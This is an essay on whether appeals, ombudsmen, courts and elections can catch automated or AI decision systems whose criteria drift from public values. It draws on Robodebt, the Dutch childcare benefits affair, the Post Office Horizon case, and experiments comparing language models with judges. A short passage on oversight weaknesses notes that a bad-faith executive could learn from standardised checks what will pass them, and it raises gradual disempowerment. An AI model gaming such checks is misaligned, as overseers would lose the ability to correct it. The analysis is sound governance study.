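# Whether elections, courts and audits can detect and correct AI decisions that depart from public values

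## What it means for AI decisions to depart from public values, and who is supposed to notice

Governments and companies increasingly let artificial intelligence (AI) systems decide, or largely decide, who gets a benefit, a medical treatment, a grant or a job. Democracies have long-standing ways to catch bad official decisions: the people affected appeal, auditors inspect, courts review, journalists publish, and voters remove governments. These mechanisms were developed for human officials. People disagree about whether they would detect an AI system that had come to decide on grounds the public does not share, and whether they could correct it.

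Take an invented but ordinary case. A state agency can pay for home care for some of the elderly people who apply, and it ranks them with a machine-learning model. The ranking behaves roughly like a weighted sum of two scores out of ten: how badly the person needs help ($N$), and how much later nursing-home spending the help is likely to avoid ($B$). The legislature told the agency to consider both, and the agency's published policy puts need first. Suppose the model's effective weights start at 0.8 on need and 0.2 on savings, and that after engineers retrain it on newer data they sit at 0.5 each. Two people are competing for the last place:

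| Applicant | $N$ | $B$ | $0.8N + 0.2B$ | $0.5N + 0.5B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Ben | 6 | 8 | 6.4 | 7.0 |

Ana gets the place before the retraining, and Ben gets it afterwards. A reviewer would find no mistake in either file, because Ben is eligible and has a real need, and the reason given in Ana's letter, that others ranked higher, is true. Someone who compared the average need of recipients before and after the retraining, over a few thousand cases, might see that the agency now runs a different programme from the one in its policy, though a change in the mix of applicants could also explain the difference.

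A *delegated decision* is one that a person or body with authority leaves entirely or mostly to an AI or other automated system. The home-care ranking counts, even if a clerk signs every letter. The *criterion* is whatever determines the system's decisions, written down or not, so here it is the 0.5 and 0.5, even if the agency's manual says otherwise. *Value divergence* is a lasting difference between the criteria a system applies and the public values it is meant to serve. Random mistakes, such as a typist entering Ana's need as 6, do not count. *Public values* are what a community has settled on or would endorse, as shown by its law, its stated policy and its considered opinion. These can conflict. In the example, the statute mentions savings, the policy puts need first, and voters might want something else.

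### Four kinds of divergence

An *unlawful criterion* is the plainest kind of departure from public values. For example, the home-care model might give people lower scores because of their national origin, or because they speak another language at home, which may have much the same effect. If anti-discrimination law forbids this, whoever finds it can cite the law.

A *bad proxy* is harder to object to. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. The agency cannot observe need directly, so its engineers train the model on what each applicant's care cost in earlier years. If two people are equally frail but one lived hours from a clinic, that person's care cost less, so the model ranks them lower. Nobody intended this, and it may not break any law.

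Ana's case is *a change of weights within lawful discretion*. Discretion is the range of decisions that the law leaves open to the decision-maker. The statute sets no ratio between need and savings, so both sets of weights are legal. A governor could have announced the new ratio and defended it at the next election, but in this example nobody chose it.

Finally, a departure may be *a pattern visible only across many decisions*. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes a hypothetical city that buys one platform to coordinate traffic, energy, sanitation, policing and budgeting, and later lets it set its own intermediate objectives. Investment shifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well. Police patrols concentrate where recorded incidents are high, and the extra patrols record more incidents, which appear to confirm the system's predictions. No single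 decision is clearly wrong. Santoro says he based the example on patterns in real municipal systems.

These kinds of departure overlap, since a bad proxy or a shifted weight may also show up only in aggregate. The city differs because the harm comes from decisions feeding back into later decisions, so there may be no single faulty criterion to find. The distinction still matters because appeals, audits, courts and elections are unlikely to address the same kinds, and later sections cover which kinds each mechanism can address.

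### Who watches a delegated decision

Political scientists treat delegation as a principal-agent problem. A principal hands a task to an agent but cannot monitor the agent perfectly, and so knows less than the agent about what is going on (Magazinnik, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, MIT lecture slides). With AI, the chain has at least four members. Voters elect a legislature, the legislature instructs an agency, and the agency hands the decision to a system. Often a vendor stands between the agency and the system. Contractors had a part in 72% of the fully deployed US federal AI uses for which agencies described the development, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

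Cameron and Gordon (2021) write in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* that accountability exists where a principal can use rewards and sanctions to make an agent answer for its actions. Software can't be sanctioned, so the sanctions have to apply to the officials and vendors who run it, and they can respond only to what they know about the criterion it uses to make decisions.

Human agencies don't always do what legislatures want either. Magazinnik summarises a model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty in which the officials who acquire expertise are those with strong policy views, because expertise and discretion let them pursue those views. In that model, a legislature gets competence only by tolerating some divergence. The comparison for an AI system is therefore the *human baseline*, meaning how human officials decide the same cases, including their errors and inconsistencies.

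*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gives the standard account of how a legislature monitors agencies, and it distinguishes two methods. In *police-patrol oversight*, the legislature's staff read documents, commission studies, make field observations and hold hearings, whether or not anyone has complained. This is direct and expensive. In *fire-alarm oversight*, the legislature gives citizens and interest groups the means to watch the agency, such as access to information and standing to sue, and waits for them to raise the alarm. McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that members of Congress want credit and want to avoid blame. Such members will prefer fire alarms, which shift the work of monitoring to others and direct attention to what constituents care about. A Congress that seldom patrols has therefore not necessarily given up on oversight, and McCubbins and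 Schwartz concluded that the bureaucracy was highly accountable to Congress.

Others have doubted this, and Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe a field split between scholars who equate delegation with abdication and scholars who think oversight solves the problem. Much depends on the people in a position to raise an alarm, whom Cameron and Gordon call sentinels. Drawing on work by Canice Prendergast, they show how sentinels' interests distort what the overseer hears. A client complains when an agency wrongly refuses a benefit but keeps quiet when it wrongly grants one. In the home-care example, detection depends on Ana, because Ben has no reason to complain. She would have to suspect that the ranking had changed, though her letter gives no sign of it. If the model had drifted towards approving too many people, no applicant would have complained. Cameron and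 Gordon also report a model of dissenting judges in which a sentinel with extreme views raises so many alarms that the higher court stops listening.

### Five steps of correction

An alarm is only a beginning. For a divergence to end, five things have to happen:

1. Someone notices. This might be an applicant, a caseworker, an auditor or a reporter.
2. Someone proves the pattern. For the home-care model this takes records from many cases, and some way to rule out a change in who applied.
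3. A body with authority takes it up, such as a court, an inspector general, a legislative committee or the head of the agency.
4. That body orders a change, which requires that it have the power to do so and some idea of what the criterion ought to be.
5. The agency carries out the change and repairs past harm. Ana gets her place, or compensation, and so do the others like her, whom the agency first has to find.

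All five steps must succeed, so moderate odds at each one give poor odds overall. If each step had an independent 80% chance of success, all five would succeed about one time in three ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). These numbers are made up, and real steps are not independent, since a big enough scandal can push a case through several at once. Speed also matters. Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system for raising welfare debts, ran for years after people began to complain.

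### How much governments have delegated

The most detailed figures to hand are for the United States federal government. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises the agencies, compiles a yearly inventory of their AI uses. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites 3,611 uses from the 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tabulation rebuilt from OMB's data file, gives the same totals, from 41 agencies.

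The official category closest to a delegated decision is "high-impact" AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memorandum that governs these systems, applies the label when an AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, housing, credit, government services or health. The label applies whether or not a human oversees the decision.

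Counts of federal AI uses do not show how many decisions those uses involve, because one entry may rank millions of claims and another may be a prototype. AI Analytics lists 1,040 uses as deployed, 440 as pilots, 1,479 as not yet deployed and 314 as retired. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* gives a combined total of 1,818 deployed and piloted uses, 338 more than AI Analytics. Another 338 entries fall under none of the four stages, so the higher figure probably includes them.

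The growth rate is uncertain for similar reasons. Brookings reports that the total rose 69% in a year, while Global Government Forum, which starts from a lower 2024 figure, reports that it more than doubled. Some of the rise comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to such changes, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most uses, 447, up from 271 the year before (Government Executive, 2026), but it classifies only two of them as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 high-impact uses, Justice has 114 and Homeland Security has 55.

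The 445 may well undercount delegated decisions. The inventory leaves out the Defense Department, parts of the intelligence community, and state and local systems such as the child-welfare risk scores of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which Santoro discusses. Agencies need not list each use of ordinary commercial software, though OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) still requires an individual entry for anything high-impact. OMB's definition of AI also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, even though a fixed formula can decide a case as completely as a learned model can. Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact and then ruled that they were not, often on the ground that the AI was not the "principal basis" for the decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that she found this test "extremely narrow". The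 computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the previous administration's rules, would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all, which is easier to answer.

Comparable totals from other countries are harder to find. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, points to impact assessments, transparency registers and similar instruments in Canada, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, but gives no counts. Comparing a total from any of them with the American one would mean little without a shared definition of a "use", as NASA's jump from 18 to 425 suggests.

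### Whether the existing mechanisms are enough

The argument that elections, courts and audits are enough, or nearly enough, starts from precedent. For well over a century, legislatures have handed decisions to experts they could not follow, and they built records, reason-giving and judicial review to cope. OMB already requires agencies to test high-impact systems before use, monitor them, offer people a timely human review and an appeal where appropriate, and stop using any system that does not comply. On this view, the gaps are failures to apply the rules, which more effort can fix. Caputo, by contrast, thinks accountability has eroded, but he expects AI to help restore it. He holds that accountability requires "scrutability", meaning that overseers can understand the reasons for a decision and identify who is responsible for it. Courts, Congress and the public could use AI to query large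 administrative records for much less than human experts charge. He would have agencies keep a dossier on each model they use, and have judges defer to agencies that have audited their systems properly.

The opposing case is that opacity, scale and dependence would together defeat correction. *Opacity* makes it hard for outsiders, or for anyone, to find out which criteria a system applies. Brookings observes that officials can trace an odd result from a conventional database step by step, but may be unable to do so when an AI system suggests denying a benefit. *Scale* means that one criterion governs a great many cases at once. Santoro argues that human review of the outputs then comes too late, because designers have already fixed the objectives and trade-offs, and calls reliance on such review the "oversight fallacy". *Dependence* means that an institution can no longer do the work without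 the system, so switching it off would be very disruptive. Peterson's formal model includes governments that inherit AI workflows and find them hard to unwind. Peterson adds that a new executive acting in bad faith could learn from standardised checks exactly what will pass them. A broader version of the worry, called gradual disempowerment, is that people lose influence over institutions that no longer need them. OMB's rules let an agency's chief AI officer waive a safeguard that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", which is easier to claim the more the agency depends on the system.

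## Three automated systems that did harm for years, and what stopped them

Robodebt in Australia, the childcare benefits affair in the Netherlands and the Post Office's Horizon system in the United Kingdom are among the best-documented cases of automated systems that harmed people for years. Judges and official inquiries have reconstructed all three, so we can see at which of the five steps correction stalled. In each country, some of the people harmed complained early. Much of the delay came afterwards, when somebody had to prove a pattern of harm and get a body with authority to act on it.

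### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019 the Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the payments agency Centrelink, took people's yearly income figures from the tax office, spread each figure evenly over the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. Anyone whose average was higher had to explain the difference, and those who couldn't got a demand for repayment.

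Suppose someone earns $1,300 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and then draws benefits for 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The system averages the year's $16,900 over 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have hidden $650 in each fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (a simplified rule), the false overpayment is $275 a fortnight, or $3,575 in all. The yearly figure and the arithmetic are correct, but the calculation assumes steady pay, which people who move on and off benefits are unlikely to have.

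Average income was thus a bad proxy for fortnightly income, and using it was unlawful because the law required the real fortnightly figure. Before the scheme started, DHS's own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the later royal commission's findings. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that same year that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee a month later did not mention averaging and claimed that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford*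 (2026), which investigated six people referred by the royal commission, found that a DHS manager intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing that proposal.

DHS expanded the scheme in 2016, and by the end of that year people were openly criticizing the averaging. Some suggested it was unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, received 331 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and March 2017, according to an answer published by the Parliament of Australia.

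As early as 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why debts based on averaging were unlawful. The tribunal heard individual appeals against government decisions, and each ruling bound DHS only in that person's case. DHS could have appealed, which would have taken the question to the tribunal's second tier and made the ruling public. As The Canberra Times reported, DHS did not appeal Carney's decisions or similar later ones. The royal commission found that it "felt free to reject the reasoning" and carried on.

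At least 424 tribunal rulings went against averaging, according to a minister's statement in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The royal commission found, and The Canberra Times also reported, that DSS avoided the bad publicity that would have followed if the public had known the content and number of these rulings. The manager of DHS's appeals branch later told the royal commission that she had not read the key 2017 decision. She explained that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, 2023).

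The Ombudsman began investigating in January 2017, within months of the wave of complaints. Its April report criticised the system's usability and transparency, and the department's planning, testing and communication (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2017). The report also described the system as "capable of accurately calculating the debt" (quoted in Computerworld's *Ombudsman*, 2017). That was true for recipients who supplied their real fortnightly earnings. The false debts arose when recipients didn't, and the Ombudsman never independently tested whether the law allowed averaging in those cases.

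In February 2017 the Ombudsman's staff asked DSS for any legal advice on averaging. The department sent the 2014 warning with a new advice, and said that the older one concerned a different proposal. The royal commission found that this explanation was false, and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced the new advice, which was wrong. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a DSS deputy secretary had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman's 2017 report concluded that the scheme complied with the legislation, and DHS, which had paused the scheme in January, restarted it. Seven months before the scheme ended, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on the eight recommendations in the 2017 report.

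The scheme ended because two people sued, both represented by Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. The department recalculated the first client's debt to zero, which left the Federal Court with little to decide in her case. She was Madeleine Masterton. The second, Deanna Amato, kept her case going. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law, and on 27 November the government consented to orders declaring Amato's debt invalid, so the court never held a contested hearing on whether averaging was lawful. By then a law firm, Gordon Legal, had also started a class action.

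According to the official totals from that class action, the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement of A$112 million, on top of refunds and cancelled debts, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). He saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy.

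The royal commission, set up in August 2022 after a change of government, obtained many documents that had not come out in the class action. Commissioner Catherine Holmes concluded in July 2023 that the scheme was clearly unfair and probably illegal by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. She found it disheartening that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and other checks had been ineffective. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing tribunal decisions with significant legal conclusions, giving department heads a statutory duty to assist the Ombudsman, and empowering a body to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle.

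The new documents also led the court to reopen the compensation settlement. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Jonathan Beach set aside the 2021 settlement orders and approved a further payment of up to A$548.5 million. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. About 116,000 people have registered. Many can choose between an individual assessment and a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750. The fixed payments are due by February 2027, and the last individually assessed payments should arrive by the end of July 2028. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds the A$1.7 billion the original budget package was supposed to save.

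Appeals did not correct the system, even though the tribunal rejected averaging in hundreds of cases. The Ombudsman failed because it relied on evidence from the agencies it was investigating. Lawyers whose clients did not have to pay them ended the practice through litigation, and an inquiry with the power to compel documents established who had known what.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

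The Dutch tax administration paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked their entitlement later. Two things went wrong, and accounts of the affair often treat them as one.

One was a risk-scoring model the administration introduced in 2013 to choose whom to check. It learned from past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, scored each new application, and passed the high-scoring ones to a civil servant. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the civil servant got no information about why a score was high. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in July 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as an indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

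The other was the repayment rule, which did not involve machine learning. If a parent could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the administration reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €12,000 and could not document €500 of their share might owe all €12,000.

Officials also selected people without using the model. Some 300 families whose cases opened the scandal had used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven, which a fraud team suspected. So a family could be ruined without any algorithm having flagged it. If the repayment rule had been proportionate, a high risk score would usually have led to an unpleasant check and a modest bill.

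Parents appealed, but for years they lost. The Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, read the statutes as leaving no discretion. Under its reading, a parent who could not prove the full costs had no established entitlement and had to repay everything received. Because parliament had fixed this result, the judges thought they could not consider whether it was out of proportion to the fault. Some lower courts read the law more leniently, but the Division overruled them.

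On 23 October 2019 the Division changed its interpretation of the law, although the wording was the same. It now held that the administration could take account of what parents had actually paid and had to weigh the consequences before demanding money back. In a review of its own conduct published in November 2021, the Division concluded that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long, and its chairman apologised to the parents. The Australian tribunal had reached the right answer but had little effect, whereas the Dutch court had the authority to stop the harm but upheld the decisions that caused it.

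The National Ombudsman did better than his Australian counterpart. In August 2017 he reported that the administration had treated the Eindhoven families unfairly, and he recommended compensation, which he could not order. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the administration, had given similar advice that March, but her superiors disregarded it. Her memorandum became public only in 2020.

Pressure came from outside the executive. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for the Eindhoven parents, collected enough files to see that the cases were connected. Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws brought the story to national attention from 2018. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents from ministers. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee chaired by Chris van Dam reported in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented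 Injustice") that the executive, parliament and the administrative courts had all contributed to the harm. The government resigned a month later.

Compensation has been slow, partly because nobody had a reliable list of victims. Early estimates put the number of wrongly accused parents at about 26,000. By 2025 nearly 70,000 people had applied, and the administration had accepted roughly 40,000 of them. Accepted parents receive at least €30,000. Those with larger losses can claim more, but this requires reconstructing many years of a family's finances. That work was still unfinished in 2025, when Sandra Palmen was the state secretary in charge.

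### The Post Office's Horizon system

Horizon was an accounting system built by the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. The Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. It calculated how much cash a branch should hold, and if there was less in the till, the Post Office held the subpostmaster (the self-employed person running the branch) responsible for the shortfall. Some shortfalls existed only in the software. One bug, named after the Scottish branch of Dalmellington, recorded the same cash delivery several times if a user repeatedly pressed "enter" at a frozen screen. The branch then appeared to have lost money it had never received.

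People decided who was guilty, but they treated Horizon's output as proof, and English law encouraged them to. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, an official law-reform body, which thought it burdensome. Courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless the defendant produced evidence that it wasn't, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs.

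Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, challenged Horizon at her trial in 2010. She asked for records of its faults, received only some of them, and went to prison. More than 900 people across the United Kingdom were convicted in cases that involved Horizon evidence. The Post Office prosecuted about 700 of them itself, although it was also the alleged victim and the investigator. Thousands more people used their own money to cover shortfalls.

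The second step took longest in this case. Subpostmasters who phoned the helpline often heard that nobody else was having such trouble, and each trial dealt with one branch. Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales in 2003, looked for others in the same position. *Computer Weekly* published the accounts of seven subpostmasters in May 2009, and Bates and others formed a campaign group that year. In 2013 Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants hired by the Post Office, reported software defects. That July a lawyer advising the Post Office warned it that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified in its prosecutions was not a reliable witness. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting by 2015, but it kept defending Horizon and did not tell most of the people already convicted what it had learned.

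A civil action by 555 claimants, *Bates v Post Office*, finally proved that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. In his judgment of 16 December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser also found that the version in use until 2010 was not remotely robust. The case succeeded because the claimants had commercial funding, could pool claims from hundreds of branches, and could make the Post Office and Fujitsu disclose technical records. They settled for £57.75 million and kept perhaps a fifth of it after costs.

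The criminal convictions still stood. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 in April 2021, but each person had to apply, and many no longer trusted the courts. By the start of 2024 fewer than 100 had cleared their names. In the first week of January ITV broadcast the four-part drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*. Most of the facts had been public for years, and a statutory inquiry was already hearing evidence. Within days the government promised legislation. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act became law on 24 May 2024 and quashed hundreds of convictions at once. Scotland passed its own Act soon afterwards.

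By June 2025 the government had paid over £1 billion to more than 7,000 claimants. In July the inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, reported that around 10,000 people were eligible for redress and that at least 13 may have killed themselves because of the affair. Neither the drama nor the 2024 Act, which quashed past convictions, changed the presumption about computers that had helped to produce them. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming that presumption in January 2025, a quarter of a century after the old safeguard was removed.

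### How long correction took

Times in the table start at the first credible warning from outside the responsible agency. "Authoritative finding" means the ruling or court order after which the agency could no longer claim that its practice was sound.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2015 | 2005 | 1999 |
| First credible outside warning | March 2017 (tribunal) | August 2017 (Ombudsman) | May 2009 (press) |
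| Authoritative finding | November 2019 | October 2019 | December 2019 |
| End of the practice | November 2019 | October 2019 (repayment rule) | About 2015 (prosecutions) |
| Repair | Last payments due July 2028 | Unfinished in 2025 | Convictions quashed 2024; payments continuing in 2025 |
| *Start to warning* | 1 year 8 months | About 12 years | About 10 years |
| *Warning to finding* | 2 years 8 months | 2 years 2 months | 10 years 7 months |
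| *Warning to end* | 2 years 8 months | 2 years 2 months | About 6 years |

The length of the delay depends a good deal on which warning it is measured from. DSS lawyers raised doubts about averaging before Robodebt began, and counting from then would make that delay about five years. An independent expert criticised Horizon in 2003, in a civil case over a branch in Lancashire, and counting from his report would add six years. The start dates are also rough. The Dutch rule, for instance, did far more damage after the administration intensified its fraud checks in 2013.

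Even on these generous dates, the authorities took more than two years to act on a sound warning. For part of that time, the responsible agencies had legal or technical advice against their position, but it did not reach the people who could have used it. Repairing the harm takes even longer. If the Australian payments finish on schedule, compensation will have taken 104 months, twice the 52 months that the scheme ran.

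### What these cases leave open

These systems were mostly simple rules or faulty software, and none was an AI system that had developed its own criteria. Robodebt's calculation was a division and a comparison, so it would fall outside OMB's definition of AI. Horizon's bugs were closer to the typist's error in the previous section than to value divergence, but the errors recurred and always carried the Post Office's authority. The Dutch risk model comes closest to modern AI, but the scandal began when parents noticed enormous bills. The regulator's finding about nationality came nine months after the court had abandoned the repayment rule. If the model had only selected parents for checks unfairly, without the bills, the affair might have taken longer to surface.

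Someone who thinks existing institutions are adequate can point out that the main obstacles to correction were concealment, unpublished rulings and a bad legal presumption, which are not peculiar to AI and which legislation can address. A sceptic can reply that if a formula simple enough to check with a payslip lasted more than four years, a criterion that nobody can identify by inspecting the system will last longer. This is plausible but not certain, because an agency unaware of the fault would have less reason to mislead an Ombudsman.

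A more basic problem with reasoning from scandals is that we know only the cases somebody caught. If $N$ seriously harmful systems exist and institutions expose a share $p$ of them, we will know of about $pN$ cases. Three known cases are consistent with three harmful systems and perfect detection, or with 300 systems and a detection rate of 1%. We could not distinguish these possibilities by learning more about the three cases.

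The delays in the table are a biased sample for the same reason. The table doesn't yet include faults that take 40 years to expose, which makes correction look faster than it is. It also omits faults that an agency finds in the first month and quietly fixes, because they never lead to a royal commission, and this makes correction look slower. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

The kind of harm also affects whether a fault is detected. All three systems demanded money from identifiable people who knew they had done nothing wrong. Someone billed for a false debt has a strong reason to complain and a document to show a lawyer. Ana, in the home-care example, has only a letter telling her truthfully that others ranked higher. To estimate how often faults like the one in her case go undetected, someone would have to thoroughly examine a random sample of automated systems, whether or not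 anyone had complained about them.

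## Choosing a standard and telling a changed criterion from ordinary error

Before overseers can call a system divergent, they have to say what they are comparing its decisions with. They could use the statute, the agency's stated policy, measured public opinion, or the decisions human officials made in the past. The same system can meet one of these standards and depart from another.

In the home-care example, the ranking's weights on need and savings moved from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each. The statute mentions both factors, and the policy puts need first. Suppose a survey finds that most residents want priority for people who have waited longest, which neither version of the model provides, and that before the agency had a model, its caseworkers chose as if need and savings counted equally.

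| Standard | Weights 0.8 / 0.2 | Weights 0.5 / 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Meets it | Meets it |
| Stated policy | Meets it | Fails |
| Public opinion | Fails | Fails |
| Past human decisions | Fails | Meets it |

Anyone who wants to defend or attack either version can find a standard that suits them, so an overseer should choose the standard before looking at the results.

The statute has the most authority but leaves the most questions undecided. The policy is more specific, but the agency can rewrite it to match whatever the model does. Survey results depend on how the questions are worded and how much respondents know. Past decisions are plentiful, and engineers often train models on them, but they show only what officials did. A model trained that way, like the Dutch one, can learn the officials' prejudices. Past decisions are therefore better evidence of whether a criterion has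 changed than of whether it is right. To judge whether it is right, it makes sense to treat the law as the outer limit, use the policy within that limit, and turn to public opinion where the policy is silent or someone proposes to change it.

### Whether the public has values to depart from

One objection is that there is no single set of public values to compare AI decisions with. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, accept that "the public interest" has no universal definition, and that people interpret associated values such as fairness in different ways. A poll doesn't solve this, because a majority may not recognise a threat to an interest everyone shares, such as freedom from harassment, when the threat falls only on a marginalised group. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that how strongly a technical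 fix for discrimination should correct for a disparity is a question of values, and that there is often no neutral way to allocate scarce resources. If so, someone who says a system departs from public values might mean only that they would have decided differently.

Cohen and Suzor follow the philosopher Philip Pettit in holding that citizens can challenge decisions through courts and ombudsmen as well as elections, and that these challenges help a society work out what the public interest is. For this to work, the people affected must be able to organise, no single body can hold all the power, and independent information must be available. Cohen and Suzor are writing about AI companies, but the Horizon case suggests that the same conditions matter for public bodies. The subpostmasters won after forming a group, reaching an independent court and obtaining Fujitsu's technical records.

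People who disagree about the best answer can also agree that some answers are wrong. With the scores given earlier, Ana ranks above Ben whenever the weight on need exceeds 0.625, so someone who favours 0.7 and someone who favours 0.9 would both give her the place. They may also agree about who is entitled to set the weights, and nobody with that authority chose the new ones.

This reply works well for unlawful criteria and for departures from a clear policy. It is weaker where neither law nor policy covers the criterion, as with waiting time here. An overseer can then show that the criterion changed, but someone with political authority has to decide whether the change was good.

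### How consistent human officials are

Human officials often decide similar cases differently. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared asylum decisions in the United States. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88%. In one regional asylum office, some officers approved no Chinese applicants while others approved as many as 68%. Applicants from the same country can have stronger or weaker cases, but it is unlikely that one judge received nearly all the strong ones by chance.

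In a controlled experiment, Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann gave 61 US federal judges the same hypothetical dispute over a car accident and asked which state's law applied. Of the judges, 52% gave the answer that the researchers considered legally correct, about the rate expected from a coin toss.

So an AI system's disagreement with a particular official proves very little. Checking whether its approval rate falls within the human range doesn't help much either, because a range from 5% to 88% would include almost any rate. It is better to compare the system's average decision with that of officials, and to compare which kinds of people win and lose under each.

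For example, suppose the home-care policy calls for a weight of 0.8 on need. Half the caseworkers use 0.6 and half use 1.0, while a model always uses 0.6. The caseworkers and the model are all 0.2 away from the policy. But the caseworkers are right on average, and Ana has an even chance of beating Ben, depending on which caseworker gets their files. Under the model, she and everyone in a similar position always lose. The model treats like cases alike, which is an improvement on the Miami court, but it also applies one group of caseworkers' departure from policy to the whole programme.

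### How AI criteria compare with human ones

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare the criteria of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with those of people. The experiments use different standards, which affects what counts as a divergence.

The first possible standard is formal law. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. In a simulated war crimes appeal, the researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, who followed precedent less closely. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had. Posner and Saran tried to make it decide more like a judge, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel would rule or telling it to consider sympathy.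 Their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), reports that GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

*Silicon Formalism*, a follow-up, gave GPT-5 the car-accident dispute. Wyoming has a firm rule applying the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which the researchers treated the law of the state where both parties lived as the correct answer. They also varied the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic, making eight versions of the case. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, according to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, an account on a French technology site.

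Other models did not all adhere to the law this strictly. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the same study, gives 100% for Gemini 3 Pro, 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 79% for o4-mini, 75% for Llama 4 Maverick, and 50% for both Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1. An agency that replaces one model with another could therefore change its criterion without changing its instructions.

Whether GPT-5 diverged depends on the standard. It followed the law more closely than the judges did, so it departed from past human practice. Posner and Saran see the judges' flexibility as a strength, because a judge can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. In a 2026 lecture covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked whether anyone would want law students as judges. He also suggested that models learn the "official story" in judicial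 opinions, which may differ from how judges really decide.

The car-accident results give this defence of the judges only limited support. Sympathy had no significant effect on their decisions in that experiment, so there is little sign that they were trying to help a deserving party. They may have been using the latitude a loose standard allows, or they may have preferred the content of one state's law, which the design could not separate from the form of the rule. Each of the eight versions had only seven or eight of the 61 judges, so comparisons between versions are rough.

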